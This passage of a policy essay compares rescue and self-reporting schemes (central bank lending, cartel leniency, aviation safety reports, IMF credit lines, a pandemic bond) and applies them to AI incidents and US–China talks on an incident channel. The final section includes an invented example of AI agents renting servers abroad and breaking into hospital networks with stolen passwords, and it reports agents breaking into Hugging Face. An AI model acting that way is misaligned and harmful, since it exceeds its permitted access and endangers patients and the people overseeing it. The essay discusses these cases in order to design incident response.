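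In one of their numerical cases, converted here into dollars, assets are worth anything from zero to $100 million, with every value equally common, and each project brings a gain of $25 million. Without government intervention, buyers pay $25 million for an asset. Firms whose assets are worth up to $50 million sell, because they get $50 million from the sale and the project combined. The assets sold are worth $25 million on average, so buyers break even. Firms with more valuable assets refuse to sell at that price and give up their projects.

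Suppose the government now offers $65 million. If nobody knew who accepted, every firm with an asset worth up to $90 million would sell in the first period, and the second period would be the same as it was without the government. But when acceptance is public, strong firms want to avoid being mistaken for weak ones, and the model has two possible outcomes, depending partly on the size of the offer.

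In one, which can arise only if the government offers less than this, strong firms accept the offer and then stay out of the second-period market. Buyers know that the recipients still trying to sell are mostly weak, so they pay these firms less. Firms that sold privately in the first period suffer too, and prices fall below $25 million. The second-period market ends up worse than if the government had done nothing.

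In the other outcome, the only one possible when the offer is $65 million, many strong firms refuse the offer and wait. Buyers take refusal as a sign of strength, so in the second period they pay $65 million to firms that did not accept help but only $25 million to those that did. Accepting help therefore costs a firm $40 million on its second sale. Over the two periods, firms sell as many assets as they would if the government had kept the recipients secret, though some of the sales come later.

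Che and colleagues recommend generous terms, whereas Bagehot wanted emergency lending to be expensive. Generous terms rule out the first outcome, which in the numerical case cannot occur once the government offers more than about $60 million. A generous offer attracts so many weak firms that refusing it becomes a convincing sign of strength. They say stigma was not a serious problem in 1873, because the British system concealed who had borrowed. They also advise against offering several programmes with different terms, because a firm's choice among them gives buyers another clue about its strength.

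Governments have tried to hide this clue by making everyone take part. In October 2008 Henry Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, compelled the heads of the nine largest banks to join a rescue programme together, so that joining would not make any one of them look weak. Ford had more freedom to choose and refused rescue loans that year, partly to present itself as the healthiest of Detroit's carmakers.

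The model is about reviving a market. It is less encouraging for a central bank that wants early warnings, because in the better outcome many firms respond to generous terms by not asking for help. Firms in the model also make no choices about risk, so it cannot show whether generous terms would make them careless.

### What American banks paid to avoid the discount window

A bank that does not borrow from the central bank may fear stigma or may not need the money. In August 2007 the Federal Reserve tried to attract borrowers to its discount window by halving the penalty to half a percentage point and lengthening the loans from overnight to as much as 30 days. It also said it would regard borrowing as a sign of strength, but few banks borrowed.

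In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans, usually for 28 days, through a new Term Auction Facility. The auctions were open to the same banks and accepted the same collateral as the discount window, and all winners paid the lowest successful bid. In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2011), Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues used the auctions to test for stigma.

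Suppose the window charges 3 per cent. A bank that bids 2.9 per cent either wins and pays at most that rate, or loses and can still borrow from the window at 3 per cent. If it bids 3.4 per cent, it risks paying more than 3 per cent for much the same loan. The window's other terms were at least as good, since a bank could repay a window loan early. Banks therefore had no reason to bid above the window's rate unless they wanted to avoid the window.

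The study covered 185 banks in 21 auctions between December 2007 and September 2008. About 56 per cent of the bids were above the window rate. Occasional mistakes cannot explain this, because half of the banks that bid above the window rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. From March 2008, most auctions settled above the window rate, so the winners usually paid more than they would have at the window.

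The high bids exceeded the window rate by an average of 44 basis points. Figures from two private markets for secured loans were similar, at 42 and 46 basis points. After Lehman's bankruptcy, when lenders were trying to identify which bank would fail next, the premium in the auctions jumped to 143 basis points.

These are lower bounds, because a bank that bid 44 basis points above the window rate might have been willing to pay more. But on an $85 million loan for 28 days, 44 basis points is only about $29,000. The bids are strong evidence that banks avoided the window when they could borrow elsewhere. They do not show that stigma could cost a bank anything like the $30 million in the invented example, or how many banks in trouble asked nobody for help.

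The auctions seem to have reduced stigma in two ways. A fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, so no single borrower stood out. Winners also waited three days for their money, which a bank about to run out of cash could not do, so taking part did not look desperate. But the wait also meant that the banks most in need of help could not use the auctions. Armantier and colleagues also found more signs of stigma outside New York. The Federal Reserve published weekly lending totals for each of its districts, and outsiders could more easily guess who had borrowed in a small district.

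### Northern Rock

Banks had reason to fear that their borrowing from central banks would become public. In August 2007 the *Financial Times* reported that Deutsche Bank had used the discount window, and *The Guardian* reported that Barclays had borrowed from the Bank of England. Both banks survived the news, but Northern Rock failed after its own request for help became public.

Northern Rock funded its mortgages largely with money borrowed from financial markets, and in August that funding dried up. It asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the BBC reported the request on the evening of 13 September, before the authorities had announced it. The next day customers queued outside Northern Rock's branches to withdraw their savings. British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full, so anyone with more than that had good reason to withdraw early. The queues ended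 after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits. An official British report that Armantier and colleagues cite concluded that the leak was instrumental in Northern Rock's demise.

The leak cannot fully explain the run, since Northern Rock was already in serious trouble and the reports about Deutsche Bank and Barclays had not set off runs. But the Bank of England's agreement to help did not calm Northern Rock's customers. Other banks could conclude that asking for help was dangerous even if the central bank agreed. If the bank in the example expected the damage to its reputation to cost more than $35 million, it would not ask for help even if help were certain and free.

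### Whether the stigma has faded

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve removed the penalty at the discount window, cut the rate to 0.25 per cent and stopped publishing totals by district. The eight largest American banks announced that they had all borrowed from it, to show others that doing so was safe. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (2024, revised March 2026), find that stigma nevertheless persisted.

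Their evidence comes from individual federal funds loans (overnight loans between banks) made from April 2014 to July 2024. If a bank pays more for such a loan than the window charges, they take this as a sign of stigma.

Before the pandemic, banks almost never paid more than the window rate for federal funds. The exception was two days in September 2019, when cash was scarce and banks borrowed about 10 per cent of their federal funds above that rate, at an average premium of 43 basis points. On 20 March 2020, three days after the large banks' announcement, domestic banks paid more than the window rate for 83 per cent of the federal funds they borrowed, although the average premium that month was small.

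The signs of stigma faded over the following months and returned in July 2022, eight months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In the year after June 2023, small domestic banks still paid more than the window rate for about half of their federal funds. These loans averaged $1.3 billion a day, at an average premium of 13 basis points. Armantier and colleagues put the extra interest at nearly $500 million. This looks far too high, because 13 basis points on $1.3 billion is about $1.7 million a year. Even a mild dislike of the window could explain why banks paid so small a premium to borrow elsewhere.

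Another possible explanation is that federal funds loans need no collateral, while the window requires it. But during the turmoil of 2023, banks that overpaid for federal funds could have borrowed 76 per cent of the money from the window against collateral they had already placed there. About two-thirds of the collateral behind window loans consisted of assets that private lenders usually refuse, so banks gave up little by pledging it.

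The study also casts doubt on the assumption in stigma models that lenders are right to suspect banks that borrow from the central bank. Only 0.4 per cent of the window's borrowers failed during the ten years, compared with 0.7 per cent of all banks in the sample and 2.4 per cent of those that had paid a premium to avoid the window. Of 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid such a premium in the previous 90 days and only one had borrowed from the window.

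Avoiding the window was thus a better sign of weakness than using it. This may be partly because the study counted only primary credit, the window loans reserved for sound banks. The loans may also have kept some borrowers from failing. Either way, a lender who learned only that a bank had used the window had little reason to expect that bank to fail.

Armantier and colleagues suggest that habit may sustain the stigma. Before 2003, a bank had to show that it had nowhere else to borrow before it could use the discount window, and bankers learned to avoid it if at all possible. If habit is the cause, better terms may change behaviour only slowly. Recent proposals would speed up lending through the window and require banks to place collateral there in advance, and in February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on modernising it. These changes would help banks that want to borrow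 but can't do so in time, without giving reluctant banks a new reason to ask.

### When another bank knows first

A central bank can learn about a troubled bank not only from the bank itself but also from other banks, which watch their trading partners closely and may notice a problem before the authorities do. In *Talk and the City*, Dietrich and Gehrig (2025) ask whether an authority can trust what these other banks tell it.

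In one model, many investment banks keep deposits in a single large bank that the whole system depends on. One investment bank learns before the others how sound the large bank is. It can withdraw its deposit first, and it can send the authority a message that costs nothing and that nobody can verify. The authority has a fixed budget, so any money it spends on a rescue leaves less for public services.

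The informed bank's report to the authority depends on its own interests. If it has no better use for its money, it wants the large bank to survive and may report the danger truthfully. But if its owners care little about public services, it may ask for a rescue that is too large or unnecessary. If they care a lot, it may keep quiet about a problem that a small rescue would solve. If it has found a better investment elsewhere, it reports that all is well, whether or not that is true, and withdraws its money.

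The authority can therefore interpret the message only if it knows something about the sender's finances. Reassurance from a bank that is withdrawing its deposits deserves little trust. Dietrich and Gehrig cite research on the German banking crisis of 1931, when some banks knew which others were likely to fail and used that knowledge to withdraw their deposits in time.

The sender in the model risks nothing by lying. But in the example of the two banks with bad loans, exaggeration was unprofitable because a bank that called a good loan bad had to sell it for 80 cents on the dollar. An authority that could check messages later and penalise false ones might also get more honest reports from informed banks.

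### When terms that secure care suppress reports

In the earlier examples, a bank took care if its chance of a free rescue was below one half, or if rescue was certain but cost more than $30 million. Suppose the rescue terms are set at these thresholds and the troubled bank has a 60% chance of coping alone. Staying silent has an expected cost of $40 million, so the bank reports only if reporting would cost less.

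| Terms of help | Cost of reporting now | Bank reports once its chance of coping alone falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and free | $35 million | 65 per cent |
| Certain, with a $30 million charge | $65 million | 35 per cent |
| Even chance, free | $52.5 million | 35 per cent |
| Even chance, with a $30 million charge | $67.5 million | 5 per cent |

Of these terms, only certain, free help leads the bank to report now. If the bank's chance of coping alone falls by five percentage points a day, charging for help or leaving it uncertain delays the report by six days. If the central bank does both, the delay is twelve days, and by then the bank is almost sure to fail without help.

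The figures for care and for reporting come from different hypothetical banks, so the exact delays mean little, but the conflict between care and reporting does not depend on them. Once a bank is in trouble, a flat charge for help and doubt about getting it both make reporting less attractive, because a bank that keeps quiet and recovers avoids the charge and the uncertainty.

Stigma causes much of the conflict. If asking for help did not hurt the troubled bank's standing, reporting would cost it $22.5 million if it had an even chance of free help, and $35 million if help were certain but carried a $30 million charge. Both are less than the cost of staying silent, so the bank would report at once. A central bank that can keep requests confidential, or persuade lenders that they are routine, therefore has more freedom to use terms that encourage care.

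Leniency towards banks that stay silent and then fail has the opposite effect. Suppose the troubled bank expects an even chance of a free rescue if it says nothing and then fails. Staying silent then costs it $20 million on average, less than the $35 million it would lose by reporting even if help were certain and free. Better terms for early reports may achieve little if banks expect the central bank to save them anyway.

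The central bank can also discourage banks from staying silent, for instance by charging those that knew of their trouble and hid it. Competition authorities similarly fine cartel members but promise leniency to the first one to confess.

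## Schemes outside banking that promised their terms in advance

From 1978, United States prosecutors decided case by case whether to prosecute a cartel member that confessed. Since 1993, they have promised not to prosecute the first member of a cartel to meet published conditions. This change from discretion to a rule is the closest available test of how certainty of leniency affects the decision to confess.

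### Cartel members who confess first

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. In the United States, these firms face criminal fines and their executives can go to prison. A firm granted leniency is not charged by the Justice Department, so leniency does for a cartel member roughly what a rescue does for a bank.

John Shenefield, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, announced its first corporate leniency policy to a meeting of company lawyers in April 1978, according to Competition Policy International's *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (2019). A firm that reported a cartel before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors kept the final decision. Hammond, then the division's director of criminal enforcement, reports in *Lessons Common to Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity* (2000) that few firms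 applied and that the policy did not expose a single international cartel.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of August 1993 replaced prosecutors' discretion with six conditions for firms that come forward before an investigation. For example, the Antitrust Division must not have heard of the cartel from anyone else, and the firm must have acted promptly to end its part in it. A firm that meets all six gets leniency automatically. Hammond admits that prosecutors had to "swallow hard" over some applicants they would have preferred to charge.

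*Status Report* (Hammond, 2002) records that applications rose from about one a year under the old policy to more than one a month. According to a U.S. Department of Justice speech, the rate peaked at about two a month. The increase took several years because lawyers and companies were slow to trust the new promise.

An invented example shows why certainty about leniency could matter so much. Investigators have a 30 per cent chance of catching a firm. If caught, the firm would pay a $100 million fine and $20 million to its victims, so silence costs it $36 million on average. If it confesses, it still pays its victims $20 million, and it also pays the fine unless prosecutors grant leniency. Confessing is cheaper on average only if the chance of leniency is above 84 per cent. If leniency is automatic, confessing costs $20 million, so the firm comes forward.

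If the fine were only $3 million, however, silence would cost $6.9 million on average, and the firm would keep quiet even if leniency were certain. Before the 1993 revision, the largest American antitrust fine was less than $3 million. In the five years to 2000, the division imposed more than 30 fines of $10 million or more, including one of $500 million. The leniency policy caused some of this increase, because confessions exposed much larger cartels than the division had found before. But heavier fines also gave the next firm more reason to confess, so we cannot credit the whole rise in applications to the certainty of leniency.

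In 1993 the division also made leniency possible for firms that come forward after an investigation has begun, and it extended automatic leniency to directors and employees who cooperate. The second change may have mattered a great deal, because the executives who decide whether a firm confesses are often those who would otherwise go to prison.

Only the first firm to confess qualifies, and Hammond says that some firms have missed leniency by a few hours. Each member of a cartel therefore has reason to fear that another will confess first. If that fear raises the chance of discovery in the example from 30 to 60 per cent, silence costs $72 million on average, and the firm would confess even if the chance of leniency were only a little over 48 per cent. Fear of a rival's confession can make up for some uncertainty about leniency, which is another reason not to attribute the results to the automatic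 rule alone.

A firm that does not expect investigators to succeed may refuse to cooperate, as the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche did. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Prosecutors told it that they were also investigating vitamins and invited it to cooperate. Its executives denied knowing of a vitamin cartel, although the company was leading one and continued to do so. The French company Rhône-Poulenc later confessed and paid no fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million. Rhône-Poulenc's executives lived where they could not be extradited to the United States for antitrust offences, so Hammond thinks the company confessed mainly to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine.

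Counting applications cannot show whether leniency reduced the number of cartels. A promise of forgiveness might encourage cartels by giving each member an easy way out. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied this question using 20 years of American cartel charges. Nobody can count secret cartels, but the number prosecutors discover gives some information about them.

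Suppose there are 100 secret cartels, and each year prosecutors find 10 per cent of them, or 10, while 10 new ones form. If leniency raises the success rate to 15 per cent, prosecutors find 15 in the first year. The stock of hidden cartels then shrinks until discoveries fall back to 10 a year, the number that form. If discoveries settle well below 10, fewer cartels must be forming. An early jump followed by a fall below the old level is therefore a sign that leniency both exposes and deters cartels.

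Miller's tests are consistent with both effects. Guaranteed leniency for the first firm does not seem to have made firms more willing to offend, which is encouraging for a rescuer worried about moral hazard. But the method compares the years before and after 1993, so it cannot separate the effect of the automatic rule from the effects of the other changes made that year or of prosecutors' growing interest in international cartels.

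Europe provides a partial comparison. Under the European Commission's first leniency programme, in 1996, a cooperating firm learned only at the end of the case how much its fine would be reduced. Cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 give no evidence that this programme made collusion harder. The Commission made immunity more predictable for the first firm to come forward in 2002, but those data end too soon to show much of the effect.

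The American promise became less effective over time. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that fines and the number of firms coming forward both fell over several years, which led the division to revise its policy in April 2022. Leniency had been automatic throughout the decline. Lower fines may have made it less risky for firms to stay silent, or fewer confessions may have left the division with fewer large cases to fine. The revision also made leniency conditional on firms reporting promptly after they discover an offence, which creates a new uncertainty for their lawyers.

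### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

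The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975). If anyone reported an unsafe incident within five days, the FAA promised to waive disciplinary action against everybody involved, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reports went to the FAA itself.

The terms were clear and generous, but pilots and controllers did not trust the FAA. It had run a similar scheme for near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. When it withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply and the scheme collapsed. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) says that most aviation organisations opposed the new programme and that it produced very little.

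In April 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. NASA staff removed everything that could identify the reporter and returned the part of the form with the reporter's name. The waiver stayed much the same, yet the number of reports rose about tenfold. Soon more than 5,000 a year were arriving, while the designers had expected 2,000.

This is good evidence that a clear promise is not enough if whoever receives the report can also punish the reporter. The comparison is imperfect because, before NASA began, the FAA had also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the system to their members, and had agreed to remove references to individual airlines from the database. Those endorsements may account for part of the increase.

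The guaranteed waiver made it harder for the FAA to enforce its rules. Langhorne Bond, who ran the agency, told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 it had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to abandon 116 because of the waiver. He complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond saw this as abuse, although for preventing accidents it is close to what the scheme was meant to do. In 1979 he proposed ending the waiver and keeping only the anonymity.

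John Burton, a congressman who examined the abandoned cases, replied that about 28 per cent of them had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. The two sides compromised. From July 1979, the waiver protected only the person who reported, not everyone involved, and only if that person had no previous violation. The FAA could still record that a violation had taken place.

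The current terms, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), are similar. A pilot who breaks a rule pays no penalty and keeps their licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. The pilot must also have a clean record for the previous five years, and must prove that they reported within ten days of the violation or of when they should have known about it.

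In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the NASA system, divides this protection into two promises. "Use immunity" means that the FAA will not use a report as evidence against its writer. "Transactional immunity" means that the FAA will not penalise the writer for the incident, even if somebody else tells the agency about it. Reynard thinks a reporting scheme could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity. He also thinks the broader waiver would eventually have destroyed the programme, because the FAA could not have tolerated it for long.

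Reporting did not collapse when the FAA narrowed the waiver. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. This growth is weak evidence of the value of immunity, because flights increased and electronic forms made reporting easier. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell from about 108,000 to 66,000, though the terms did not change.

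Immunity may also matter to fewer reporters than the 1979 debate implied. Eisenbraun cites a study that found only about 3 per cent of reports concerned matters the FAA might have punished. Many of the other reporters may still have valued the promise of immunity, since a pilot who has just had a frightening landing may not know whether they broke a rule.

### The Justice Department's wider promise

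The Justice Department has recently tried to make its treatment of other corporate crimes, such as fraud and bribery, more predictable. Until 2025 its Criminal Division had a stated presumption against charging companies that reported their own misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right. In May 2025 it replaced the presumption with a promise not to prosecute such companies if there were no aggravating circumstances. In March 2026 the department extended the policy to almost all corporate crime except cartels, which stay under the older leniency programme.

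The new policy replaced separate ones that parts of the department and local US attorneys' offices had written. A company deciding whether to confess could not be sure which office would take its case, so a promise from any one office had limited value. The department says its aim is "uniformity, predictability, and fairness", according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

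Companies that meet every condition of the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy avoid charges. Those that narrowly miss can get an agreement not to prosecute and a reduced penalty, and prosecutors have discretion over the rest. Companies that report and cooperate fully also avoid a monitor, an outsider who supervises a company's conduct at the company's expense (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026).

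Near misses matter because a company may report before it knows all the facts and later learn that it does not qualify for the best terms. Crowell's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) notes that the 2026 version reduces the discount in these cases, which makes reporting early riskier. It also notes new wording that may let prosecutors drop charges outside the policy. This wording gives prosecutors useful flexibility, but if companies that kept quiet start to benefit from it, the promise to those that reported will be worth less.

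There is no good evidence yet on whether more companies are coming forward, because the policy is only months old and investigations often take years. The policy also lacks the race to confess that made cartel leniency so effective. A company that has committed fraud alone has no partner who might confess first, though it may still fear a whistleblower.

### The IMF's two credit lines

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency. In 1999, after the Asian crisis of 1997–98, it created the Contingent Credit Lines to help well-run countries that might suffer from panic elsewhere. Under this scheme, the IMF would test a country against published standards in calm times and promise it a loan if it passed, a process called prequalification. When the scheme expired on 30 November 2003, the IMF (2003) announced that no member had used it.

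One reason was that the promise was less certain than it looked. A country that had qualified still had to pass a second review, called activation, before it could draw the money in a crisis. It might reveal its worries by applying and still not receive a loan. A 2000 IMF review of its lending discussed the IMF's discretion at this stage, the cost of the loans, the reaction of markets and the problem of exit.

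Exit was a problem because the IMF could withdraw its approval if a country's policies worsened. Investors would see the withdrawal as a public warning from an institution that knew the country's finances well, and it could start the panic that the credit line was meant to prevent. The IMF would foresee this and might hesitate to disqualify a country that deserved it. But if investors expected the IMF to hesitate, its approval would reassure them less. This is again the problem of time inconsistency, but in a decision to withdraw help rather than give it.

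These fears could outweigh the benefit of an assured loan, as a hypothetical example shows. A country has to refinance $40 billion of debt each year. It faces a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in which the credit line would save it $3 billion, so the line is worth an average of $150 million a year. It also faces a 10 per cent chance of losing its eligibility, in which case lenders would charge it two percentage points more, or $800 million. That risk reduces the line's average value by $80 million, to $70 million. If lenders also read the application itself as a sign of weakness and charge a quarter of a percentage point more, the country pays an extra $100 million and is better off not applying.

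Price does not seem to have been the scheme's main obstacle. In November 2000 the IMF halved the initial surcharge on the loans, from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and made activation easier, but no country signed up. The scheme may have failed partly because countries strong enough to qualify could usually borrow cheaply from private lenders, while those that most wanted insurance did not qualify.

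In March 2009 the IMF introduced the Flexible Credit Line, also for countries with very strong policies. It removed the activation review, so a qualifying country can draw the whole amount at once, and it attaches no further policy conditions. Mexico obtained a line of about $47 billion that April, and Poland and Colombia followed within a month. Chile, Peru and Morocco joined later. Most countries kept the line as insurance and never drew on it, but Colombia drew about $5.4 billion in December 2020, during the pandemic.

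Removing the second review probably helped, but circumstances had also changed. The crisis had begun in rich countries, so a request from Mexico in 2009 reflected less on its own management than it would have in 2001. Three countries also applied at almost the same time, which made each one less conspicuous. The need for insurance was obvious, and private lenders were retreating everywhere.

Take-up has remained low, with only six of the IMF's 190 members having held a line by 2023. Countries can also still lose eligibility. Poland gave up its line in 2017 without difficulty, because it left by choice and its economy was growing. But Colombia lost its assured access in April 2025, when the IMF put it on hold pending a review. The country's public finances were deteriorating at the time, and investors were becoming more worried about it.

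### The pandemic facility and its formula

The World Bank tried to remove all judgment from the decision to pay. Donors' money had arrived slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, so the bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Its insurance part began in 2017 and could pay poor countries up to $425 million over three years. Investors bought $320 million of bonds and took on the rest of the risk through other contracts. They earned a high rate of interest, but lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in a published formula.

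The formula gave investors and countries the same information, much as Vinogradov recommends for bank rescues, and no official could refuse a payment for political reasons. But investors would take the risk only if they could estimate it and nobody could dispute the result, so the triggers relied on confirmed deaths, spread between countries and the time since the outbreak began. Triggers like these are easy to verify once an outbreak is large, but they do little to help stop it while it is small.

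The weakness became clear in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an Ebola outbreak began in August 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. An insurance payment for Ebola required at least 250 deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second eligible country. The outbreak passed the first threshold within months. A few infected people crossed into Uganda and died, but health workers there contained the disease, so the outbreak never met the second condition and the insurance did not pay.

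The facility also had a smaller cash fund, which its managers could spend at their discretion. They gave the Congolese response more than $60 million from this fund. The response received nothing from the part of the scheme with the precommitted rule.

COVID-19 did meet the formula, but late. The rules allowed no payment for a coronavirus until 12 weeks after the start of the outbreak, which meant late March 2020. The disease also had to be spreading fast enough in the poorest countries. It failed this test in early April and passed on 17 April. Ten days later the facility allocated $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million each on average. This was nearly four months after China reported the first cases and more than six weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic. The World Bank did not renew the scheme.

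The delay came from the chosen triggers, not from automatic payment itself. A formula based on the first confirmed cases would have paid sooner, but any scheme that pays on early signs will have some false alarms. This one would have paid for many outbreaks that died out by themselves, and investors would have charged more to cover those payments.

### Visibility, eligibility and timing

Secrecy can explain at most part of why some schemes succeed. Pilots report to an agency that conceals their names, while countries had to apply for an IMF credit line in view of their lenders, a difference consistent with the evidence on stigma at the American discount window. The Antitrust Division also keeps the names of leniency applicants confidential, but Hammond lists four major cases, including vitamins, in which the applicants announced their acceptance in press releases. Once investigators are about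 to expose a cartel anyway, a firm that has leniency looks better than its partners. Applying hurts a party's standing when outsiders would otherwise have thought it healthy.

A party can lose its eligibility in all of these schemes, but the effects differ. A pilot with a recent violation loses the waiver for the next one, without any reaction from lenders. A cartel member loses automatic leniency if another firm reports first, which gives it a reason to report quickly. A country that loses an IMF credit line is harmed by the announcement itself, so the risk of losing the line is a reason not to apply.

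The schemes also differ in who starts the process. A pilot or cartel member can start it by reporting a problem the day it comes to light. The pandemic facility's insurance required deaths in two countries before it paid, so a health ministry could not get money sooner by reporting its first cases promptly. If the ministry then contained the outbreak, the insurance paid it nothing.

The authorities may punish pilots and cartel members who stay silent, which gives them another reason to come forward that countries considering an IMF credit line did not have. The FAA could suspend a pilot's licence, and the Antitrust Division could seek a fine of $100 million or more. A country that ignored the Contingent Credit Lines faced no penalty and kept its reputation. Certainty alone therefore cannot explain why some of these promises worked, because those that drew many reports also offered a way to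 avoid punishment.

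## What rescue would mean in an AI incident, and what has been agreed so far

A central bank rescues a bank by lending it money, but money is seldom the first thing needed in an AI incident. In an invented example, a company learns that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, have rented servers in four other countries and installed software there that uses stolen passwords to enter hospital networks. The company can stop its own model within minutes, but the software on the rented servers keeps running. The company does not know which hospitals the software has reached, and its lawyers warn that anything it admits may help people who sue it.

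### Forms of help

| Form of help | Who could give it | Would it tempt anyone to take less care? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Government testing institutes, security firms, other AI developers | Somewhat: a company sure of outside experts may keep a smaller emergency team |
| Analysis of the model and its logs | The same bodies, if the company lets them in | Little: the company has to open its records to outsiders |
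| Computing power | Cloud companies, large developers, governments with data centres | Little for large developers, which have plenty; somewhat for small ones |
| Warnings to exposed networks | National cybersecurity agencies | Little, unless the company would have paid for the harm that the warnings prevent |
| Coordinated shutdown of accounts or servers | Cloud and payment companies, police | Somewhat: the company may spend less on controlling its own agents |
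| Money for victims | Governments, insurers, a fund that developers pay into | Strongly, if it replaces compensation from the company |
| Relief from liability | Lawmakers and prosecutors where the harm occurs | Strongly |
| Relief from retaliation | The government of the affected country | Mainly governments, which may supervise their own companies less |

The last column is based on reasoning, not measurement. Each entry depends on whether the help removes a loss that the people deciding on precautions would otherwise bear.

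Suppose the company has a 15 per cent chance of such an incident each year, and precautions costing $3 million a year would reduce it to 5 per cent. An incident does $200 million of harm to hospitals, of which the company must pay $40 million. The precautions save the company an average of $4 million a year, so it takes them. Now suppose a cybersecurity agency can warn hospitals quickly enough to halve both the harm and the company's share. The precautions then save the company only $2 million a year, less than they cost, so it stops taking them. The average harm rises from $10 million a year to $15 million, even though each incident does half as much damage.

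But if the company never had to pay anything, it would take no precautions with or without the warnings, so the warnings would cut the average harm from $30 million to $15 million. Moral hazard is therefore a smaller worry where companies already pay little for the harm they do to others, although these companies are also less careful to begin with.

Governments may have little technical help to give. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. They write that China has no central, specialised body of this kind. Many of the country's most experienced technical people work in private institutes, which have no authority to inspect a company's internal logs.

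Export controls could also hinder lending computing power across borders. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers (Global Times, 2026). An American cloud company that wanted to help a Chinese laboratory analyse an incident might first have to check whether this was allowed.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Interest in such a channel grew after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

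On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's lead economic negotiator, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

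Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but each government published its own summary of what the two had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both summaries. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November.

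SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News, describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details".

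Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described a direct channel the two countries would use to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The threshold for using the channel has changed with each account. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The two governments then wrote of AI incidents in general, and in November Bessent spoke of serious ones. The hospital break-ins in the example would count under the governments' wording and probably under Bessent's November wording. They would count under his September wording only if officials regarded hospitals as a matter of national security.

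The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement might prevent some incidents, but it does not address who helps whom after one.

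The two armed forces have a more established routine. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. For AI, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their dialogue, which was to work out the details of their cooperation. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

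### An undefined incident and silent companies

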